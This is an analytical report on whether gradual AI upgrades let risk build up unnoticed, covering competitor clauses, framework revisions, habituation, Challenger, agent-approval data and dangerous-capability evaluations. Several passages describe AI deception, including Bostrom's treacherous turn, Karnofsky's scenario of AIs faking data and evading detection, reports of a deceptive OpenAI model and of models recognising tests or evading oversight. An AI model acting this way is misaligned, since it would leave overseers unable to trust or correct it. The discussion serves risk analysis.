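Each of the three companies could truthfully say that its own withdrawal would reduce the risk by only 2.9 points. If all three withdrew, the risk would fall from 89% to zero. The three individual reductions add up to less than 9 points, so measuring each company's contribution this way leaves most of the risk unattributed.

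Marginal figures are much more accurate when each company's risk is small. If two models each have a 1% chance of causing a disaster, the second adds 0.99 percentage points to the total risk, almost its full 1%. Marginal risk therefore understates a developer's responsibility most when the other developers are already very dangerous, which is also when a developer is most likely to invoke a competitor clause.

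The calculation leaves out some important factors. If all the companies use similar techniques, their systems may share the same flaws, in which case an extra company adds even less risk. But another competitor may also make everyone hurry. And because the calculation counts only the effect of one company's choice, with everyone else's held fixed, it ignores the possibility that one company's withdrawal could make it easier for the others to agree to stop.

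The strongest defence of a company in this position is that it may be safer than its rivals. Suppose the third developer has a 30% chance of making its system safe, rather than 10%, and each of the three is equally likely to be first. Its entry lowers the chance of catastrophe from 86.4% to 82.7%. This resembles Anthropic's case for staying in the race, and the arithmetic supports it if the company really is that much safer. However, the company would have lowered the risk by less than four points, leaving it above 80%.

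Courts do not always accept the excuse that others would have caused the harm anyway. Williams and colleagues give the example of someone who works at five asbestos mines and develops a fatal cancer, when exposure at any two would have been enough to cause it. No single mine could have prevented the cancer by protecting its workers, but some legal systems would hold all five liable. An AI company that recognised a risk, introduced a safeguard and later weakened it to match a competitor would also struggle to argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

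### When the framework itself changes

Even a fixed limit gives little protection if the developer can quietly rewrite it. Zhu collected the public versions of twelve developers' safety frameworks, along with the changelogs and announcements for each revision, and tracked 710 commitments through twelve pairs of successive versions. Zhu counted a change as material if it affected, for example, what a commitment covers, when it applies or how firmly it binds the company. Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the developer's account of the revision would learn about each change.

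Eight of the revisions came with such an account, and they contained 392 material changes. For 252 of these, or 64%, the account did not identify what had changed, though in some cases it mentioned the general subject. For 118 changes, or 30% of the total, it did not mention even the subject. xAI made the other four revisions and published no account of any of them.

Twelve revisions of the frameworks made 306 material changes to existing commitments, of which 230 weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Where a revision had an account of its changes, the account did not identify 70% of these changes, compared with 52% of those that strengthened a commitment. The revisions also added 173 new commitments, so these figures do not show that the frameworks became weaker overall.

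Google DeepMind had set a threshold for AI that substantially accelerated AI research, for instance to twice the 2020–2024 rate. In version 3.0 it replaced that fixed baseline with "historical rates", while announcing that it had "sharpened" its definitions. If "historical" comes to include later and faster years, a model will have to do more to reach the threshold.

OpenAI disclosed the competitor clause in its changelog for version 2, but not the footnote, described earlier, on models fine-tuned from one below the High threshold. It also did not mention that it had replaced a commitment to continue enabling outside research and government access with a discretionary clause about third-party testing. Anthropic made 86 material changes in its February 2026 rewrite and, on the strict reading, did not identify 58 of them. It explained at length why it had loosened its unilateral commitments,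 but did not mention dropping a promise to maintain a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

Versions of Anthropic's Claude did much of the study's classification, including of Anthropic's own policies, and Zhu was the only human to check it. The models' classifications often differed on whether a developer had fully or only partly announced a change. Eight revisions are too few to show which kinds of announcement work best. Zhu does not infer that companies hid anything on purpose.

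The simplest remedy is to publish a marked-up copy showing every change. Anthropic has published these for five revisions, but not for the large rewrite. California requires developers to justify a material modification within 30 days, and the EU's Code of Practice calls for a changelog explaining how and why a framework changed. A company can meet either requirement with a general description, so Zhu proposes that developers be required to list each material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens a commitment.

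### Trains and hip implants

Other industries also judge new products by comparison, and the results depend on the baseline they choose. Williams and colleagues cite GAMAB (from the French for "globally at least as good"), a principle in European transport regulation that a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. Because the rule allows no increase in risk, small increases can't add up, and the standard rises whenever the best existing technology becomes safer. Under a competitor clause, the baseline is instead a developer with weaker safeguards. According to the brief, it is hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it relax its precautions because a rival had killed more people.

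The transport principle would be hard to apply to AI. A new train does much the same job as the old one, which has an accident record. A new model may be able to do something no earlier model could, and nobody knows how safe the existing models are. A new train also usually replaces an old one, whereas several companies' models remain in use together.

US regulation of medical devices shows how differences can add up when each product is compared with an earlier one. Under the 510(k) procedure, manufacturers can sell many kinds of devices after showing the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that each new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, which may have qualified the same way. They often need no new clinical trial, which saves time and money when the differences really are minor.

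The ASR XL, an artificial hip whose metal surfaces rubbed against each other, reached the American market by this route. Its maker, DePuy, recalled it in 2010, after UK data showed that about one in eight patients needed another operation within five years. In 2013 Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced its regulatory ancestry in the *New England Journal of Medicine* through dozens of devices over more than five decades, including metal hips that had gone out of use because too many failed. In 2016 the FDA began requiring manufacturers of metal-on-metal hips to provide direct evidence of safety and effectiveness.

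The hip implant fits the boiling-frog argument better than Boeing's single large revision of its flight software does. The regulator compared each device with its predecessors, and none of those comparisons established that the final design was safe. An AI company that judges each model only against the last one could make the same mistake. But most devices that reach the market through this procedure do not fail like this, so the example shows what can go wrong but not how often it will.

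### Fixed baselines and total limits

Anthropic already uses a fixed historical baseline for part of its assessment. Its threshold for help with new biological and chemical weapons is based on what a team could achieve with the model that would otherwise require a world-leading specialist. One example it gives of "otherwise" is a world with only the best AI models of 2023, which testers can approximate by giving a comparison group only older tools. A developer can use this baseline to decide whether a model is dangerous and still consider its competitors when choosing safeguards, so naming a baseline is of limited use unless the developer also says which decision it applies to.

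The Frontier Model Forum objects that a developer who was the only one holding to a fixed standard might fall behind less careful competitors, and might be unable to maintain it without an industry-wide agreement. Also, once every leading model greatly exceeds what was possible in 2023, comparing a new model with a fixed baseline from that year no longer shows whether the new model adds a little danger or a lot.

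Developers could avoid this problem by publishing both figures. In the earlier example, a company would report that its model raises risk by 0.2 points over today's level and by 2.2 points over the level before modern AI. The smaller figure would help it choose safeguards, and the larger one would show how much the series of releases had raised the risk in total. Where the estimates are too uncertain for percentages, it could make the same two comparisons in words. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) recommends comparing models with appropriate base cases to tell minimal from substantial increases in risk, and leaving a margin of safety for errors in the estimates.

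The Forum suggests that developers could promise to keep their standards at least as strict as the industry's current baseline, and share enough information for others to do the same. This would prevent any one company's standards from falling below its competitors', but all of them could still slowly lower their standards together.

Only a limit on the total risk from all developers would address the whole problem. If ten companies each add one percentage point of risk a month, the total rises by up to ten points, but no company's own assessment would show that increase. Someone would have to estimate the total, set a maximum and decide how much each company may contribute, and the information needed to do this barely exists. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), frameworks differ in how they define risk levels and thresholds, how often they require tests and how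 large a safety margin they leave, so a regulator could not simply add up the companies' findings. The limit would also have to be set in terms of absolute risk, which developers find hardest to measure.

Precise figures may not be necessary, however. In ordinary risk management, an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk at the planning stage, before it analyses a particular danger (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*). A government could do the same for AI by naming a few conditions under which every developer must stop and justify its next release, such as good evidence that widely available models can guide a novice through making a biological weapon. These conditions would apply however small the latest upgrade was.

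### Models that cannot be recalled

Baselines matter most for *open-weight models*, whose weights anyone can download. A company can restore a safeguard on its own service or withdraw the model, and the baseline for its competitors then falls again. But the company cannot retrieve weights that people have already copied. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint publication of Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) describe such releases as irreversible.

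Safeguards on these models are also easy to remove. Users can often undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests with a little fine-tuning, and one skilled team can publish the altered version for others to use. Tse and colleagues therefore advise developers to test the most dangerous version that a well-resourced group could produce, not just the version they intend to release. They also recommend lower capability thresholds for open-weight models than for models available only through a company's own service.

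Marginal reasoning is soundest when the baseline is an open-weight model. A competitor can download the model and test what it can do, and can assume that determined users will remove its safeguards. If the model can already help with some attack, blocking the same help elsewhere may do little to stop a skilled attacker. But each such release permanently raises the baseline for everyone who uses this argument, including the developers of the next open-weight model.

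The Concordia AI framework relies partly on a moving baseline. It calls for the most intensive testing of open-weight models that exceed the best closed ones, and only light measures for those well below them. As the best closed models improve, an open-weight model with a given level of ability therefore requires progressively less testing, although it is no less dangerous. Tse and colleagues recognise that small increases can compound across releases, and ask developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend should change the threshold for release.

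The effect on total risk also depends on how well society can defend itself. Defenders can run open-weight models on their own computers, adapt them and use them to find weaknesses, so the same model may be safer to release after hospitals and software companies have had time to prepare. The framework recommends staged release for models in the middle of its risk scale. Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3. It gave the model to selected security partners for testing, then widened access, and published the weights last, so it could have decided against publishing them at any earlier stage.

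## Why users and institutions accept each step and find it hard to go back

People often have reasons to accept each upgrade and later to resist giving it up, even though a company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it at any time. They may treat the good safety record of earlier versions as evidence that the next one is safe, stop noticing changes that would once have surprised them, or come to depend on the service. Better evidence can correct a mistaken inference, but it does little for a firm that no longer has the staff to work without AI.

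### Learning from a good record

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in a passage reprinted as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, Bostrom described how a good safety record could mislead people. In his story, AI gradually comes to operate trains, cars and military vehicles. A driverless truck crashes into oncoming traffic, and a drone fires on civilians. Investigators blame the systems' poor judgement, so engineers build smarter ones, and accidents become rarer. People conclude from real data that smarter AI is safer AI. Anyone who still worries has to explain why earlier alarms were false and argue against large industries and scientists who have built their careers on the technology.

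Meanwhile, researchers are testing a more general AI in an isolated environment, where it behaves better as they make it more intelligent. They release it, and disaster follows. Bostrom calls this reversal a *treacherous turn*. The AI cooperates while it is weak and acts on its own goals once it is strong enough.

How much the good record should have reassured anyone depends on whether danger gives early signs. Suppose a line of AI systems is either safe at every level of ability or dangerous above some level it has not yet reached. If it is the dangerous kind, let $q$ be the chance that each upgrade below that level reveals a problem. After $n$ upgrades without one,

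$$\text{odds of danger} = \text{earlier odds} \times (1-q)^n.$$

If $q$ is 10%, twenty clean upgrades cut the odds of danger to about an eighth of what they were. If $q$ is zero, as in Bostrom's story, no number of clean upgrades changes them.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tells a later version in the Cold Takes post *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*. It starts with customer-service AIs that give false information and insult people. Companies train them to behave better, the problems become rarer, and some observers conclude that the market is enough to keep AI safe. More capable AIs later fake research data and exploit security holes to steal money. Companies train against that too, and incidents fall again. In an imagined debate, one speaker points to a chart of falling incidents and predicts that a big enough model will never cause an incident.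 The other replies that the AIs may only be getting better at avoiding detection.

A drop in recorded incidents can mean that fewer happened or that the company caught a smaller share of them. A company that catches half of 100 incidents records 50. It would record only 5 if the true number fell to 10 and it still caught half, or if there were still 100 and it caught one in twenty.

People in Karnofsky's story are reassured at first, but many demand a halt to development after groups of AIs cooperate to rob a bank. By then AIs run much of the economy, and whenever someone works out what a faulty system did, developers have already improved on it. Karnofsky says the story's details are very unlikely to match the future and that his case for worrying about deceptive AI is far from watertight.

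The AI researcher Matthew Barnett argues that language models don't fit Bostrom's story. He thinks they are already general AIs, and that they do what people want because their training worked, rather than as a strategy for gaining strength before they strike. If he is right, their good behaviour is real evidence of safety, and people who cite it are not making the mistake Bostrom described.

Barnett's reply is weaker for the newest models than for earlier ones. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it was reportedly more deceptive, and developers now worry that models recognise tests. But these problems came to light before any catastrophe. This also differs from Bostrom's story, where test results only improve. In the formula, $q$ seems to be above zero, though nobody knows by how much.

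An AI's good record can mislead people even if the AI never pretends. Bostrom describes a system whose goal is to make its sponsor happy. For years it does this by being helpful, charming and profitable. Then it becomes intelligent enough to see that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. Its earlier good behaviour was genuine, but it had fewer options then.

An obedient system can also become dangerous through its users. A chatbot may have written emails faultlessly for years, but that is very little evidence of what will happen once it can help somebody make a weapon. Karnofsky likewise expects serious dangers from AI that does exactly what its owners want, including its use by an authoritarian government. If the system isn't deceptive, however, a good test should reveal the new ability, so people could avoid wrongly inferring from the old record that the system is still safe.

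### Getting used to change

People may also stop noticing a change, whatever they believe about its risks. The best evidence concerns the weather. In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) studied 2.18 billion Twitter posts from people in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. They compared the number of posts about the weather in each county and week with how far the temperature was from its 1981–1990 average. They then checked whether people commented less on unusual temperatures after their county had had several years of them.

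People did comment less. After about five years of unusual cold in a row, the cold no longer attracted extra comment, and interest in unusual heat faded faster still, although the estimates for heat were less precise. The pattern suggested that people judged the weather against what they had experienced between two and eight years earlier, and above all between two and four. If $T_y$ is the temperature in year $y$, their baseline was

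$$B_y = \sum_{k=2}^{8} w_k\,T_{y-k},$$

where the weights $w_k$ add up to 1. If the temperature rises by a steady amount $r$ each year, the gap between this year's temperature and the baseline is $r$ times the average lag. With a rise of 0.05 °C a year and an average lag of four years, the gap is always 0.2 °C, whether the warming has lasted for ten years or a hundred. People with such a baseline notice how fast the temperature is changing but not how far it has risen.

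Moore and colleagues also checked whether people had stopped remarking on unusual temperatures because they had adapted to them. They measured the mood of posts that did not mention the weather, and found that unusual temperatures still made it worse after five to ten years of exposure.

Someone who compares an AI service with the version from a year or two ago might likewise see about the same improvement every year and lose track of the total. This is an extrapolation, since nobody has run the equivalent study on AI. Changes in AI should be harder to notice than heat in one respect, because a heatwave is unpleasant for everyone in it, while an upgrade usually makes a service better and few users will ever try its most dangerous abilities. But Moore and colleagues suspected that people would get used to storms and floods less easily than to average temperatures, and a serious AI incident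 is more like a flood.

The way people present data also affects whether others notice a trend. *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025) reports an experiment in which 799 people each saw one graph about a fictional town with cold winters. Some graphs showed the average winter temperature over 80 years, and others showed only whether the town's lake froze each year. The researchers generated the graphs in pairs with equally strong trends. In the preprint by Liu, Snell and colleagues, participants rated climate change's impact on the town at an average of 7.5 out of 10 for the lake graphs and 6.6 for the temperature graphs.

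A second experiment, with 398 people, suggested why. Of those who saw a lake graph, 73% thought there had been a sudden change, compared with 56% of those who saw temperatures, although the underlying rate of change was constant in both. A statistical model for detecting sudden changes tended to make the same error with the lake data, but could fit the gradual rise in temperature as ordinary variation.

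A public statement that a model can now complete a particular attack might therefore get more attention than a gain of a few points on a hacking test. Capability thresholds turn rising scores into such yes-or-no findings. But participants only rated graphs of an invented town, so the experiments don't show that a clearer presentation leads anyone to act.

### Misconduct that grows slowly

Psychologists have also asked whether people tolerate wrongdoing more easily if it grows by small steps. *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009) tested this with 76 people, who looked at pictures of jars holding about $10 in pennies and approved or rejected estimates of the amount. They earned more for approving high estimates but risked a fine if a check found an estimate badly wrong. One group saw estimates that rose by about 40 cents a round until they reached $14, while the other saw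 accurate estimates for ten rounds and then a jump to $14. Over the last six rounds, when both groups saw the same inflated estimates, the first group approved 52% of them and the second 24%.

This paper is not reliable evidence for the boiling-frog argument, although it looks like a laboratory version of it. In a February 2025 statement, Bazerman said he no longer stands by the paper's claims. He had taken part in a direct replication of one of its studies, which did not confirm the original result. His statement appears on Many Co-Authors' *When Misconduct Goes Unnoticed*, a web page about where the paper's data came from. The page also records that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies and that Bazerman never had the raw data.

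Related experiments on people's own dishonesty disagree, so the argument about AI should not rest on them. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect* describes one in which people cheated at twice the rate when opportunities to cheat started small and grew. The journalist Jacobs, in *We Don’t Gradually Glide Into Corrupt Behavior*, reports four experiments in which people were more willing to take a corrupt step all at once than gradually.

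### The Challenger decision

Organisations can get used to a danger even when they hold formal reviews. On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard. Rubber rings had failed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets, and hot gas had escaped through the joint. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the history of that joint in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996).

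Under the original design, hot gas was not supposed to damage the rings at all. After a flight in November 1981, engineers found that it had. They analysed the damage and concluded that the joint still had a margin of safety, and the flights continued. When damage appeared again, they compared it with what they had already accepted. Vaughan called this the *normalisation of deviance*. In her account, engineers and managers mostly followed the rules, and took each safe return as a reason to treat the damage as normal. She rejected the common explanation that managers had knowingly broken the rules to keep to the schedule.

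The evening before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying in the forecast cold. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and the company's own managers overruled them. The engineers' case was weaker than it could have been because the discussion focused on flights with damage. The presidential commission that investigated the accident later looked at all the flights and found ring damage on all four with joint temperatures of 63 °F (17 °C) or below, but on only three of the twenty at 66 °F (19 °C) or above.

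The people responsible for Challenger had to decide whether to launch, and some of them recognised the danger. They still made the wrong choice, because years of accepting damage to the O-rings had left the engineers to prove that the launch was unsafe. An AI company could likewise accept a troubling test result because the last model had a similar one and nothing happened. The parallel is less close for a dangerous ability that leaves no trace in ordinary use, since NASA's engineers could inspect the damaged rings after each flight. Vaughan also studied one organisation and one disaster, and a case chosen for its bad outcome can't show how often such habits end badly.

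### Giving agents more freedom

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) provides more direct evidence about AI, drawn from the company's programming agent, Claude Code. At the time, users had to approve each of the agent's actions by default, but they could switch on automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among those who had reached 750 sessions.

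Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A *turn* is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is stopped. Anthropic concluded that people were changing how they supervised the agent rather than giving up supervision. Beginners check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

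That reading is plausible, but the most common reasons for interrupting had little to do with safety. In 32% of cases users supplied missing technical information or corrections, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. A user who corrects a program may still miss a security risk. The comparison also doesn't prove that experience causes trust. It covers people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February was an unusually heavy user and may have been more trusting from the start.

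The longest turns also grew. The 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes in late September to over 45 minutes in early January, then fell somewhat, while the typical turn stayed at about 45 seconds. Anthropic noted that the rise was smooth across model releases, whereas better models alone should have produced jumps. It suggested that users were building trust and attempting more ambitious work, and that the product was improving. If so, an agent can gain freedom between upgrades because its users trust it more, and a safety review that waits for a new model will miss the change.

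Approval can also become a habit. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that users approved 97% of requests for permission. Most requests were probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't show carelessness. Anthropic also hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding exercise and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

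The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Anthropic was also using the study to justify replacing most requests with an automated check. Still, the fall from 17% to 5% is the clearest sign in these data that people pay less attention as harmless requests accumulate. The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, so people seem to exercise judgement when asked about something substantial, and a few important questions may protect them better than hundreds of trivial ones.

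### Why going back is expensive

Even a firm that sees the danger clearly may keep a service it would now refuse to adopt. Suppose it expects the service to bring benefits worth $B$ over some period and to cause it harm worth $H$. Before adopting the service, it will refuse if $H > B$. Once it has reorganised its work around the service, going back would cost a further $S$, so it will withdraw only if

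$$H > B + S.$$

If the benefits are $1 million and going back would cost $2 million, the firm would refuse a new service if the expected harm were above $1 million, but would keep an existing one until the expected harm passed $3 million. This difference supports the boiling-frog argument even if no one is inattentive or mistaken. Because $H$ counts only harm to the firm, the firm may keep the service even longer if most of the harm would fall on other people.

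$S$ can rise as a service spreads because firms redesign procedures around it, connect other software to it, and stop hiring people for the work it does. Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, according to Anthropic, so losing it would disrupt about half of a normal working week. If the developer withdrew the service, it would also lose revenue while competitors kept theirs, and customers who left might not return.

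Withdrawing one upgrade is much easier than withdrawing a service. OpenAI has reversed faulty updates within days, because users could continue with the previous version. But if a danger has built up over ten upgrades, undoing the last one may remove little of it, and undoing all ten would take away most of what customers now rely on. If the danger emerged only when one final ability was added, the developer might be able to remove just that ability.

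### Losing the habit of working without AI

Going back may also be hard because people have lost skills while using AI. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested how people perform when they lose access to AI. In three online experiments, they randomly assigned a total of 1,222 Americans to work with or without an assistant based on GPT-5. The assistant already had the solution to each problem, so participants could get the answer just by asking. After 5 to 12 problems, the researchers removed the assistant without warning, and everyone worked on three more problems alone. Pay did not depend on correct answers, and participants could skip any problem.

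| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone, after AI | Solved alone, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, but weak participants who had AI could avoid exclusion by copying its answers. The second experiment used a test beforehand to remove this bias. The difference in solved problems shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipped problems was no longer statistically significant.

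How well people later worked alone seemed to depend on how they had used the assistant. In the second experiment, 61% of those with AI said they had mainly used it to get answers, and they later solved 65% of the problems without it. Those who had used it for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who never had it. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so other differences between them could explain the gap. But the pattern fits an earlier trial cited by Liu and colleagues, in which high-school students who practiced mathematics with GPT-4 later did worse without it. A version designed as a tutor did less harm.

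Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, which makes working alone feel harder and asking for help again more tempting. They compare the possible long-term result to a boiling frog. However, each session lasted only about 15 minutes, and the test came immediately afterwards. Some participants may have done worse only because they were annoyed to lose the assistant. The experiments show that people can do worse straight after losing AI, but they do not show that months of use destroy a skill or that the skill would be slow to return.

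Evidence from real work is scarcer. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 observational study in which doctors found fewer growths during colonoscopies without AI after their clinics began using it than they had before. If this happens widely, the people who are supposed to take over when an AI service becomes unsafe will be out of practice. Hospitals and firms could limit the problem by making staff do some work without AI, as airlines make pilots practise flying by hand, but they would give up some of the benefit of using it.

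### The removal of GPT-4o

Some users also become attached to a particular model. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without advance notice. OpenAI had withdrawn a flattering update to GPT-4o that April. Many users protested the model's removal. Some had built their work around how it responded, and others described it as a friend or missed its warmth. Within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers, and chief executive Sam Altman acknowledged that the company had underestimated how much people valued it.

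OpenAI gave in to those users even though it was offering them a more capable replacement. A company that had to withdraw a model for safety reasons, without a better replacement, could expect more protest, although it would also have a much stronger reason to refuse. Despite users' attachment to GPT-4o, OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026, this time with notice, after reporting that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. Most people had moved to newer models by then, so the company was dropping an old version rather than reducing what its service could do.

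### Concern and use

Surveys show a great deal of concern about AI, which suggests that people have not simply become numb to it. In a poll that AP-NORC published in October 2026, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both parties, and only 8% said too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll that September, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Our World in Data compared five surveys in November and found more Americans negative than positive about AI in every one.

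It takes repeated polls to show whether people are getting used to AI. The Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether AI's growing role in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. The share who were more concerned rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023. It was still 50% in 2025, by which time the share who had ever used ChatGPT had nearly doubled, from 18% in 2023 to 34%.

These totals don't show whether worried people use AI less than they otherwise would. To find out, researchers would have to follow the same people over time and see whether those who become more worried cut back. But the effect is probably small, because someone who stops using a chatbot loses its help and barely changes the risk to humanity, and an employee may have no choice about the tools at work. Using AI every day is therefore consistent with wanting the government to slow it down.

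The polls also lend some support to the assumption that people would have refused the danger if it had arrived all at once. But it is easier to say that AI is moving too fast than to give up a service or vote for a burdensome restriction, and none of these questions covered what people would give up to reduce the risk.

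## Whether dangerous capabilities were noticed in biology, hacking and AI research

People can worry about AI in general without noticing when a particular capability arrives. Three capabilities have advanced far enough to check whether anyone noticed: helping to make biological weapons, hacking, and automating AI research. For each one, it matters who noticed, whether they noticed before or after release, and what they decided.

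This comparison is unavoidably biased because a dangerous capability that everybody missed would have left no system cards or news reports to study. The three cases can therefore show that people are able to notice such capabilities, but not how often they miss them.

### Biology

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than it had used for any earlier model. It had trained earlier models to refuse dangerous requests and protected their weights against opportunistic thieves. For Opus 4 it added programs that monitor conversations as they happen and block a narrow range of help with biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also introduced more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights.

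Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 without having established that the model was dangerous enough to need them. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company's rules require these safeguards if a model has reached a capability threshold, or if Anthropic has not yet determined that the model is far enough below it. Anthropic had cleared the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, but warned that the next ones might not pass. It says it then began preparing the safeguards for future releases. It kept the option of relaxing them if later tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

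OpenAI took a similar step on July 17, when it released ChatGPT agent. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) states that the company had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, which was its threshold for High capability. It applied the safeguards for that level anyway. OpenAI's previous models had already been close to the threshold, and its reasoning resembled the boiling-frog argument. It wrote, "Considered in isolation, each recent increase in capability may appear minor", but believed that such increases could together take a model across the threshold.

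The test results were mixed, and no single one would have settled the matter:

| Subject of the test | Compared with earlier models | Compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Solving problems in virology experiments | No better | Above the human average of 40% |
| Correcting laboratory protocols | Highest score so far | Below the median expert's 42% |
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in print | Some gain from web browsing | Above 63%, a score that beats most PhD experts, but below the experts' joint score of 80% |
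| Hard questions that need a thorough literature search | 4 of 10 correct, against an average of 1.5 for o3 | Not reported |

OpenAI also had outsiders test the agent before its release. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that it was about as good as o3 on most tasks but better at gathering and comparing many sources. Seven other experts each spent three to five hours with a version that did not refuse requests. They thought it could help trained people a great deal, but it still made errors that could waste months of a less experienced user's work.

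The agent's behaviour apparently changed partway through SecureBio's tests. It began answering after about 15 seconds of thought instead of carrying out long searches, and its scores on two sets of questions fell below o3's. The testers noticed because the change was large and made the agent worse, but a small improvement would have been much harder to spot.

The public learned about OpenAI's decision immediately. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* noted that this was the first launch OpenAI had treated as High capability in biology and chemistry. Nolan's *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid dangerous bioweapon development* (2025) appeared in Fortune the day after the release.

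"Noticed and acted on" fits this case well, because both developers noticed the ability before release and strengthened their safeguards. But they alone decided whether to release the models, and both chose to do so. Some of the ability had also reached users earlier. Every model in OpenAI's virology comparison beat the human average, including GPT-4o, which ChatGPT users had been using since 2024 without these safeguards. Precautions can also fail. Anthropic discovered that its filters had been off for millions of exchanges with contractors.

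### Showing that a capability is present and failing to rule it out

Both companies said only that they could not rule out the dangerous capability in their models. This is a weaker finding than confirming the capability, and it usually comes earlier.

Suppose the threshold for a dangerous capability is 50 on some scale, the tests are accurate to within 5 points, and each upgrade adds 2 points. Testers can rule the capability out while the model scores below 45 and confirm it once the model scores above 55. Between those scores they can do neither, and the model takes five upgrades to cross that range. A developer that must act once it cannot rule out the danger will therefore act about five upgrades sooner than one that waits for proof.

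If the tests were accurate only to within 15 points, the uncertain range would last for 15 upgrades. Poor tests would then bring the safeguards forward under Anthropic's rule and delay them under a rule that required proof. A developer that finds the safeguards expensive therefore has a reason to improve its tests under Anthropic's rule, but to neglect them under a rule that required proof. This strength of Anthropic's rule partly addresses the worry that small steps go unnoticed because no single test result is alarming.

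The weakness appears once models do so well on a test that the developer can't tell them apart by their scores. The developer will then fail to rule out the capability for every new model, so the finding will no longer distinguish one upgrade from the next. The forum essay *Smokey, This is not ’Nam* quotes OpenAI using almost the same wording about a later launch. In October 2026 Google DeepMind wrote that it could not rule out that its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, was approaching the company's first thresholds for biological information and for hacking. It also could not rule out that the model was approaching a level of stealth at which it might evade human oversight.

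In *Gemini 4 Argon*, which quotes this passage, Zvi Mowshowitz comments that developers increasingly run many tests and then make an overall judgement. He thinks this works for a company with a strong safety culture but fails completely for one that only wants to look safe. He considers the leading companies' decisions reasonable so far, but complains that none of them will commit to anything in advance.

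The risk of AI helping people make chemical weapons was noticed, but it has received less attention and is disputed. OpenAI uses its biology tests as an indicator for both biology and chemistry because it thinks biological threats could be more severe. Anthropic also concentrates on biology. *Smokey, This is not ’Nam* criticises both companies for this. One commenter replied that AI's contribution is negligible because chemical weapons require controlled ingredients, equipment and laboratory skill, but the essay's author strongly disagreed.

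### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic made a different decision about hacking when it announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026 but did not offer it to the public. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that the company would not release the model publicly until it had safeguards for its most dangerous abilities. In the meantime, Anthropic gave access to organisations that could use the model to find and fix flaws in important software. Its *Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the partners, and more than 40 other organisations received access. *GPT-5.5 drops, DeepSeek V4 opens the floodgates* (2026) reported that by late April Mozilla had used the model to find 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser.

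Anthropic's staff noticed the danger of Claude Mythos Preview in internal tests. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) called the model's ability to turn flaws into working attacks a "step-change" over earlier models. They were less worried by its skill at finding flaws than by its ability to combine several into a complete attack. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that the 244-page model card was the first Anthropic had published for a model it was not selling.

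The UK government's AI Security Institute soon tested Mythos Preview too and found that it could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when testers directed it to. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* reported that the tests also showed the model could not reliably attack well-defended networks by itself.

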